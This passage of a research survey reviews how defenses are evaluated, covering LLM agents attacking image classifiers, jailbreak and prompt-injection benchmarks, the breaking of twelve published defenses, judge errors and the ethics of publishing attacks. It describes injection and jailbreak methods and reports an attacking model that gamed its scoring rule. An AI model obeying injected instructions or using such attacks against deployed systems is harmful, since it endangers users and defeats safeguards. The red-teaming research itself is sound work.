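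The models broke none of the defenses when asked directly to write an attack, even with eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent, a program that lets the model run code, get the result and try again. It guides the model through four tasks: run the defense, obtain a useful gradient, take one gradient step, and extend that step into a full attack with many steps.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions (75%) but only 13% of the real implementations, or 17% by another count in the same paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real implementations, breaking 11 of 51 (21%), but broke only 13 of the 24 teaching versions. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, generally did worse.

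The results by task show where the best agent failed on real code:

| Task | Defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Take one useful gradient step | 13 |
| Full attack | 11 |

Half of the agent's 40 failures came at the first task, before it had to adapt an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. These failures reflect trouble with old research code more than an inability to design adaptive attacks. The later failures better support Tramèr and colleagues' claim, since the agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

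The success criterion also makes 100% an unrealistic target. The benchmark includes variants of adversarial training that no known attack has broken. One of them classifies about 86% of unaltered images correctly, so an attack must bring its accuracy below 43% to succeed. AutoAttack and AutoAE both leave it at about 56%, and an expert would also fail on that defense.

One model reduced the benchmark's copy of k-Winners-Take-All to 2.0% accuracy, and another reduced a version of Sabre to 3.1%. No model got Ensemble Everything Everywhere below 83.7%, although Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to about 11% by hand. Carlini and colleagues caution that their copies may be simplified or badly tuned, so breaking a copy doesn't prove that the original defense is broken.

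Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed procedure works on every defense, but their broader claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong. Much of their own work was choosing known techniques and fitting them to each defense, and Yao and colleagues automated a useful part of that. An automatic attack also doesn't have to be trusted, because anyone can check whether its images stay within the perturbation limit and fool the classifier.

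The language-model results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The newest model tested dates from early 2025, and Carlini and colleagues noted that agents' scores on a standard programming benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. The best agent failed most often at handling old code, an ordinary programming skill that may well have improved since.

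## Jailbreak test suites and re-evaluations of language-model defenses

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for another person. For example, an assistant summarizing a user's inbox might follow instructions hidden in an email and forward private messages to the attacker. Some researchers also call it prompt injection when a user tricks a model into revealing its developer's hidden instructions.

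Many defenses against both attacks now exist. Test suites for these defenses appeared in 2024, and a large re-evaluation in 2025 found claims of robustness as exaggerated as any in the literature on image classifiers.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure these defenses by attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which an attack succeeds. A paper overclaims robustness when the rate it reports is too low.

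Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, defined the rate for a harmful request $y$ and attack prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the first $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's answer. The judge $c$ gives 1 if the answer carries out the request and 0 if it doesn't.

The result depends on choices that image researchers don't face. Earlier papers used simple judges that searched the answer for certain phrases, and with these, changing $T$ alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. The rate also depends on whether prompts or requests are counted. If one of ten prompts for a request works, the formula gives 10%, but an attacker who can try all ten succeeds. Robust accuracy for images likewise counts an attack as successful if any attempt on the image works.

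### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, which made the results nearly impossible to compare. Their benchmark, HarmBench, uses a fixed set of 510 harmful requests, sets the answer length at 512 tokens, and includes a language model fine-tuned to judge the answers. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410. An answer counts as a success if it is a clear attempt to carry out the request, even a poor one, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

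HarmBench tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. No attack or model did well in every test. The paper also introduced a model trained against GCG, a gradient-based attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, but the training helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG.

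*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is closer to RobustBench. Five of RobustBench's authors worked on it, and its leaderboard uses RobustBench's code. The benchmark pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The maintainers flag any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, since a model can avoid every jailbreak by refusing everything. The leaderboard labels each attack with its threat model, and successful prompts go into a public archive.

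Chao and colleagues also compared six judges with the majority vote of human experts on 300 answers. The best, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's judge and 56.0% for a simple phrase-matching rule. A judge that labels harmless answers as harmful makes an attack look stronger than it is. This error can't happen when a program checks whether an image fools a classifier.

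AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks afresh on every defended model, but neither benchmark does. HarmBench's attack methods can generate new prompts for each model, but users choose which methods to run, as they do with a library such as CleverHans. Chao and colleagues deliberately did not standardize attack code because they expected a good attack to differ from one defense to the next. When they tested defenses themselves, they reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model.

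Their results for Llama-2, given as attack success rates, show how much the choice of attack matters. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and Erase-and-Check checks for harmful content after deleting parts of the prompt.

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which another language model writes the prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
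| A popular hand-written template | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Random search with a tuned prompt | 90% | 73% | 25% |

Researchers who used only the first three attacks could have reported that Llama-2 hardly needed a defense. Chao and colleagues warn that reused prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, so even the 25% may be too low. DEEPSEC also reused its adversarial images, but without that warning.

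### Newer suites

Researchers quickly adopted parts of both benchmarks. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other papers, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5, were using its prompts, requests or judge instructions. *Peer Pressure* (October 2026) still uses HarmBench's judge to decide during training whether an attack has worked.

No jailbreak suite seems to have become the one required test the way AutoAttack did for images. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) lists five earlier benchmarks and toolboxes and adds its own. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) offers 13 attacks and 15 defenses for models that accept images as well as text. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes three large comparisons, one with 19 attacks and 9 defenses, and reports that no defense was best everywhere in any of them. *AJAR* (2026) criticizes HarmBench and JailbreakBench as static because they don't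 support attacks that plan over several turns and change course after a failure.

New attacks also appear faster than people can add them to a suite. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used cooperating language-model agents to turn attack papers into working code. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in this average, but if the individual results are also close, the system automates the work of implementing published attacks, which CleverHans's developers had to do by hand.

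The industry consortium MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and code so that attackers can't use them and developers can't fit their models to the test (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Trusted researchers and authorized auditors can examine the evidence. Secrecy prevents the kind of tuning that AutoAttack allows, but it also stops most outsiders from checking whether the attacks are any good.

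Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. On average, the three smaller models got worse by about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have changed very little. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have learned to recognize the style of a jailbreak, or may not have understood the rewritten requests.

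Like DEEPSEC's scores, the 18.65% is an average over attacks, so it understates the success of an attacker who tries all eleven. The benchmark uses only known techniques and doesn't adapt them to the model under test. Its figures are useful for comparing how well models resist common jailbreaks, but they are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Twelve defenses in 2025

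The closest counterpart to the image re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020 is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two of its members, Carlini and Tramèr, had worked on the earlier image studies.

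Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's reaction, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. They used four versions of it:

- a gradient-based search, which they ran on only one defense because such methods are still unreliable on text
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts using feedback from the target
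- a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. In the reinforcement learning runs, they also gave the attacking model the methods section of the defense's paper.

Three of the defenses, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, change the model's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. RPO adds a protective prompt, and attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%, and against the other two in every case tested. The training resembled adversarial training for images, but it relied largely on attacks prepared in advance instead of searching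 for new ones at each step. Nasr and colleagues think this is why it failed.

Four more defenses are separate detectors. The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since the user's request can't have caused them. On Llama-3.3 70B, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and adapting the attack with full knowledge of it raised that to 95%.

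#### How much depends on the model

Nasr and colleagues tested several defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar to do office tasks while reading text that may contain an injection. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed template, with the evolutionary search on 80 scenarios. The search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario.

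| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
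| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A useless defense added to that model would have scored perfectly against this attack. The search broke three quarters of the same undefended scenarios.

Attack success on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%, below the headline figure of more than 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates too. That is plausible, because a single search varies a lot from run to run, but they didn't test it.

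Some of the defenses also seem to have helped. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, although the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting reduced the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits their results for the other models better than their result for GPT-5 Mini. The original claims were still far too optimistic. On Gemini, the median successful search needed 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense.

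#### People against programs

Participants beat all 40 of the contest's challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that were also given to the evolutionary search, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the search tried only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

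The contest's success rates also depend on whether they are counted by submission or by challenge. Between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded, depending on the model, yet attackers beat 100% of the challenges. A company that wants to know whether someone will eventually get through needs the per-challenge rate.

#### What the twelve results can bear

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defenses. They followed each original paper's test procedure, so the requests, the models and the definition of success differ. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they chose the defenses for variety, so the results don't show what share of all defenses would fail.

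The attacks were harder to verify than attacks on images. During training, one of the attacking models learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring rule without showing anything about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues also skipped one important group of defenses. CaMeL and similar systems plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, so an injection can't change the plan, and the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This is a sound reason to exclude them, though five of the paper's authors had also worked on CaMeL. The researchers add that these defenses suit only some tasks and make the system noticeably less useful.

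### Adaptive tests since then

CaMeL belongs to a family of defenses that control what a model may do instead of trying to make it recognize attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence in these defenses rests mostly on tests with fixed attacks, as it did for the twelve broken defenses. They write in the abstract that every such defense has faced only fixed attacks, but later acknowledge that the developers of one, Progent, had tested it against their own adaptive attacks.

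Progent checks each action against a list of permissions. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested it on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defense succeeded 2.6% of the time.

This is weak evidence for Progent. An attacker who knows the defense can always use the fixed attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The lower figure may be due to chance, or the adaptive attack may have been poor. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template and say that their result does not establish that Progent is robust.

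The case of JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal values, closely resembles the image disputes. The original paper reported a 0% success rate for its own adaptive attack but, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), didn't describe that attack in detail or release its code. The standard GCG attack also failed to get past the detector, so *Revisiting JBShield* develops one that targets the model's refusals and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach against image detectors in 2017.

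Some new defense papers now include an adaptive attack from the start. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) states what the defender knows and tests its detector with an adapted version of GCG. However, it uses Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both small models from 2023. It measures the chance that an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection as

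$$\mathrm{eASR} = \mathrm{ASR}\cdot(1-\mathrm{TPR}),$$

where TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches. If half of all attacks jailbreak the model and the detector catches 90%, the formula gives 5%. But if the 10% that escape are all among the successful jailbreaks, the true figure is 10%. The formula is reliable only if the detector catches successful and failed jailbreaks equally often, or if TPR counts only the successful ones.

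### A filter for known secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a defense that never failed against an adaptive attacker. Deep and colleagues put three secret codes in a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker saw only the model's answers and learned from them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defense and one that combined everything.

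The results depended heavily on the length of the test. A defense that stated the security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions had leaked only a small fragment after 25 rounds, but nearly everything by round 277. The four other single defenses without an output filter failed between rounds 39 and 247, so a short test would have made all of them look stronger than they were, as ten steps of PGD had done for ensemble diversity.

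The surviving defense was a filter that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. Neither configuration with this filter leaked anything in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. (The paper gives the total for these six runs as 15,000, but it should be 30,000.)

But the filter and the scoring used nearly the same test, since both looked for exact pieces of the hidden text. If the model had spelled out a code letter by letter or put it in another encoding, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss rewording and encoding, yet still present the filter as the only defense that worked. Even a perfect version could protect only a list of exact strings, and no such list exists for harmful advice.

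Their results also support the other defenses more than their conclusion suggests. When they removed the filter from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10 out of 1. Each secret was worth 0.30, so by their scoring the attacker never obtained one. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

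### Budget, knowledge and adaptation in 2026

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, what the attacker knew and whether the attack adapted to the defense. Several 2026 papers report these details. Deep and colleagues state the number of rounds and what the attacker could see. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* assumes the same attacker capabilities for every attack and sets a query budget for each group of attacks.

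Other researchers still use fixed lists of prompts. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested defended models with 74 selected prompts per configuration, some of them from online forums. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% attack success against twelve defenses, but they did so against most of the twelve, not all. It also attributes the defenses' failures to attackers who can see a model's gradients or decision boundary, although the contest's participants could see neither.

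Developers' own reports also differ in the attacks they cover. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse a fixed set of known attacks. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) is more forthcoming. It describes small classifiers that read Gemini's internal values to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests included automated adaptive attacks, and the paper reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of these attacks. Google deployed the classifiers anyway, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop ordinary misuse with little computation.

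Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, show that an attack's success rate on a single attempt can be accurate but very misleading if reported alone. In tests with an adaptive attack tool, prompt injections against the model as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time in ten attempts and about 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred attempts was far lower, at 63.0%, so some targets were probably much harder to attack than others. More attempts may therefore not break all of them, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure rate as climbing towards certainty.

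## Which conditions behind the image suites hold for language models

AutoAttack took little compute, was free to download and was stronger than the attacks most papers had used, and it lowered the reported robustness of 48 out of 49 published image models. It depended on several features of the image problem: anyone can check whether an attack succeeded, the attacker must stay within a fixed limit, gradients make the search efficient, the evaluator has the model's weights, and the model doesn't change during the test. A public suite of jailbreaks should expose weak defenses of language models in the same way to the extent that these conditions hold for them too.

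Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also helped break the image defenses of 2020 and the twelve language-model defenses of 2025, so their view draws on long experience but isn't independent of the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The position paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 allow each condition to be checked separately.

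### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the correct class, which a program can check without error. There is no formal definition of when a language model's answer is "harmful", and Rando and colleagues point out that using another language model as the judge is circular. Non-experts also struggle to judge answers, because they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

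Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had eight automatic evaluators judge the same 1,040 answers, which two small models had given under the GCG attack. One of the authors also labelled every answer by hand. The table shows the share of answers that the annotator and two of the evaluators counted as successful attacks:

| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
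|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Researchers could conclude that Llama-3 is the more robust model if they used HarmBench's classifier, but the less robust one if they used OpenAI's moderation tool. The classifier failed to flag 14 Llama-3 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool flagged 32 answers that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The difference between the models under HarmBench's classifier could be due to chance, but if the human labels are right, the classifier did make the errors that contributed to it.

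All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), nearly all of them failed attacks, but they were not unanimous on 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator counted as successes. Another annotator might have counted different answers as successes, and only five of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed had developed their own definition of harm. The evaluators did agree about large differences, since all eight ranked a much stronger attack far above GCG. Judge errors matter most when success rates are low, as they usually are in papers that propose defenses.

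*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did only slightly better than chance at separating harmful from harmless answers, when compared with human labels for 6,642 answers that open models had given under five attacks. A different judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals, so the result shows how badly judges do on hard cases, not how often they are wrong overall. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, about 22%, though its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.

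False alarms are especially damaging when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and evaluators usually count a success if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful after a correction for false alarms. The correction was rough, because it multiplied the success rate by the share of flagged answers that were harmful. If the judge flags several answers to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than that share.

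If the judge is unreliable, a longer attack can make a sound defense look broken, which can't happen with an image attack that stays within the perturbation limit.

Many prompt injections, unlike most jailbreaks, have an exact success criterion, as attacks on image classifiers do. If an attacker wants an assistant to forward an email, for example, a program can check whether the assistant sent it. Rando and colleagues agree that success is directly measurable in such tests.

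### Limiting what the attacker may change

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in image attacks, because a model should refuse to help build a bomb however someone words the request. Attackers have used role play, strings of gibberish and very long prompts. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplies reveals no important weakness, but no accepted rule excludes it.

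Some researchers think language models are easier to defend than image classifiers because they only have to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. A classifier, by contrast, must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

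Without such a limit, evaluators also lose a useful check. An attack on an image classifier should always succeed if its limit is large enough, and this check exposed the impossible results for the error-correcting codes and Sabre. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that the check doesn't apply directly to language models, because even unrestricted attacks could not break them without considerable manual effort. A failed jailbreak attack may therefore mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack is poor.

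Researchers could still choose a limit for attacks on language models. Rando and colleagues mention restricting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length or to small changes in a sentence, and they favour narrow, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. Real attackers wouldn't keep to these limits, just as they don't keep to the 8/255 limit for images.

A limit on the number of attempts is easier to justify, since attempts cost money and may attract attention. It also makes results easier to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would not be evidence for either treatment. Researchers often make the same mistake with success rates, for example by comparing a rate for single attempts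 with one for the best of fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues add that even when two rates refer to the same quantity, the comparison is sound only if the judge and the set of requests measure that quantity validly.

### Searching for strong attacks

PGD takes little compute because colour values can be changed by tiny amounts, so one gradient can guide changes to all of them at once. Text consists of separate tokens, and there is no token halfway between "bomb" and "cake". An attacker can use a gradient to find replacements that might help, but has to try them to see whether they work.

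Nasr and colleagues report that GCG runs for 500 steps with 512 queries per step, a total of 256,000 queries to optimize a 20-token string. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries for a CIFAR-10 image, on a far smaller network.

The number of possible inputs can't alone explain the difference, though Rando and colleagues cite it as one reason. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token strings has 91 digits, while the number of allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image has nearly 3,800 digits. Gradients are still much more useful for searching the larger image space than for searching text.

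Attackers also lack a good loss function, because there is no formula for harm. The GCG attack instead raises the probability that the answer starts with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". A model may start this way and then write nothing useful, or it may comply without using the phrase.

Nasr and colleagues explain the problem through the field's history. In ordinary computer security, people find the best attacks with some help from tools, except when an attack is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Image classifiers were unusual because simple algorithms that needed little computation broke them far more effectively than any person could. A person still had to work out how to attack a new defense, but could then write a program to find the adversarial examples. Researchers who moved on to language models expected the same and built automated attacks modelled on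 those for images. These attacks were slow, computationally demanding and hard to tune, and experts often did better by trial and error.

Their experiments partly support this account. The contest's participants together did better than the automated search. But automated attacks still broke most of the twelve defenses, so automated search on text is unreliable but not useless. The comparison is a year old, and better language models may have improved the search since.

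### Access to the weights

RobustBench's maintainers get each network's weights. Researchers can also get the weights of open-weight language models, but many of the most widely used models are available only as hosted services. Developers may combine these services with filters that outsiders can't inspect.

Some services return token probabilities as well as text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent requests to 710 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of these endpoints, 23% returned probabilities for the most likely next tokens. An attacker can use these probabilities to see whether a change to a prompt is helping, even if the model still refuses.

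Not having the weights hinders attacks on language models less than it would for image classifiers, because gradient-based attacks on text are weak. The contest's participants had no access to gradients and still beat every challenge.

Access to the weights also lets an attacker change the model itself, which would be pointless against an image classifier. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the stronger attack removed a direction in the model's internal values associated with refusing. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the model and the evaluator. This result is serious for anyone who releases a model's weights, but it is a poor guide to how well a hosted model resists attackers who can only send it text.

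Companies can also restrict who tests their services. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the terms of nine model providers and found that six providers' terms could limit independent benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five have broader clauses about competing products, and it is unclear whether these would cover an academic safety test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

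### A defense that stays the same

Anyone who downloads a network from RobustBench can attack the exact model that earlier researchers tested, but the provider of a hosted language model can change its weights, hidden instructions or filters at any time, often without telling users.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recording the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over neighbouring periods and counted only large shifts. In just over four months in 2025, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all affected open-weight models, so using an open model through a hosting company doesn't guarantee a fixed target.

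The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It could also miss a change that matters for jailbreaks, because a new filter that blocks only harmful requests wouldn't change the reply to "x". Defenses could therefore have changed more or less often than these figures suggest.

Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers offer version names and that seven publish numerical safety results. None of them lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Better records are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents and lets users query old versions. Abraham and Bucknall studied public documents, so their results show that outsiders can't verify the models but don't establish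 whether providers are swapping them.

If an attack from 2025 fails against a hosted model of the same name in 2026, the developer may have made the model more robust or only blocked a few known prompts. Being able to respond to new attacks helps the defender, but it also means that a researcher may be unable to reproduce an earlier result or find out what went wrong.

### The harm from publishing attacks

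Breaking a CIFAR-10 classifier endangers nobody, but a jailbreak can help someone get instructions for a weapon, and a prompt injection can make an assistant leak a stranger's email. Attack code that helps researchers test language model defenses can therefore also help criminals.

Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their attack, but they consider withholding it more dangerous, because without strong public tools companies would deploy defenses that only appear robust and real attackers would find the weaknesses first. Rando and colleagues add that preventing researchers from studying systems has led to severe security breaches. Image defenses support the case for publishing, since outsiders with access to code and models corrected many of the inflated claims and also found mistakes in the attacks. Jailbreaks already circulate online, so secrecy may hinder independent researchers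 more than it hinders criminals.

One argument for restraint is that a test suite needs strong attacks to be useful, so publishing a good one gives a powerful tool to people who could not have built it themselves. Developers can fix an ordinary software bug, but no known repair stops jailbreaks in general, and nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Rando and colleagues worry about what secrecy does to research, but they concede that secrecy and layered safeguards have clearly helped protect users from harmful content. The MLCommons benchmark also shows that restricted testing is possible.

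The weight each argument deserves depends on what someone releases. Code that breaks a research defense on an old, small model adds little danger, but a ready-made prompt that works on a popular product could do harm the same day. Nasr and colleagues described their methods and printed example attacks, some truncated. They also explained the contest's purpose and scope to the companies whose models they used in it.

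### What could carry over

A required minimum test could still expose weak defenses. If experts confirm that an answer is harmful, the attack that produced it is valid however someone found it. The test would have to search for new prompts against each defense because, according to Nasr and colleagues, defenses with near-zero reported attack success rates on public prompts are often among the easiest to break. A required test could also make results easier to compare. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable setups sometimes make a fair comparison impossible. Using the same requests, query budget and judge would remove some of the inconsistency, even if the judge still made mistakes.

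Independent researchers can easily re-run tests on open-weight models. For hosted models, researchers can at least save every answer with the date and version name. Other people could then judge the same answers again, as Wan and colleagues did with their eight evaluators, even after the provider withdraws the model.

A column for the best known result would need more care on a jailbreak leaderboard than it does on RobustBench, where anyone can check the adversarial images behind a new figure. The column would record the highest attack success rate found so far, so a judge that mistakes failed attacks for successes could raise it permanently. People would have to confirm the successes first, and the column should combine only results with the same requests and query budget.

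Warning flags seem easier to adapt to language models. A flag should appear if an adaptive attack does worse than a fixed template, as happened with Progent, if the attack success rate is still rising when the query budget runs out, or if the result changes greatly with the choice of judge.

AutoAttack's score roughly measures the robustness of an adversarially trained image network, but a fixed attack's score can't do the same for a language model. Later attacks have barely lowered AutoAttack's figures for such image networks. In contrast, the automated search often broke GPT-5 Mini, on which AgentDojo's fixed attack had never worked, and people succeeded in some scenarios where the search failed.
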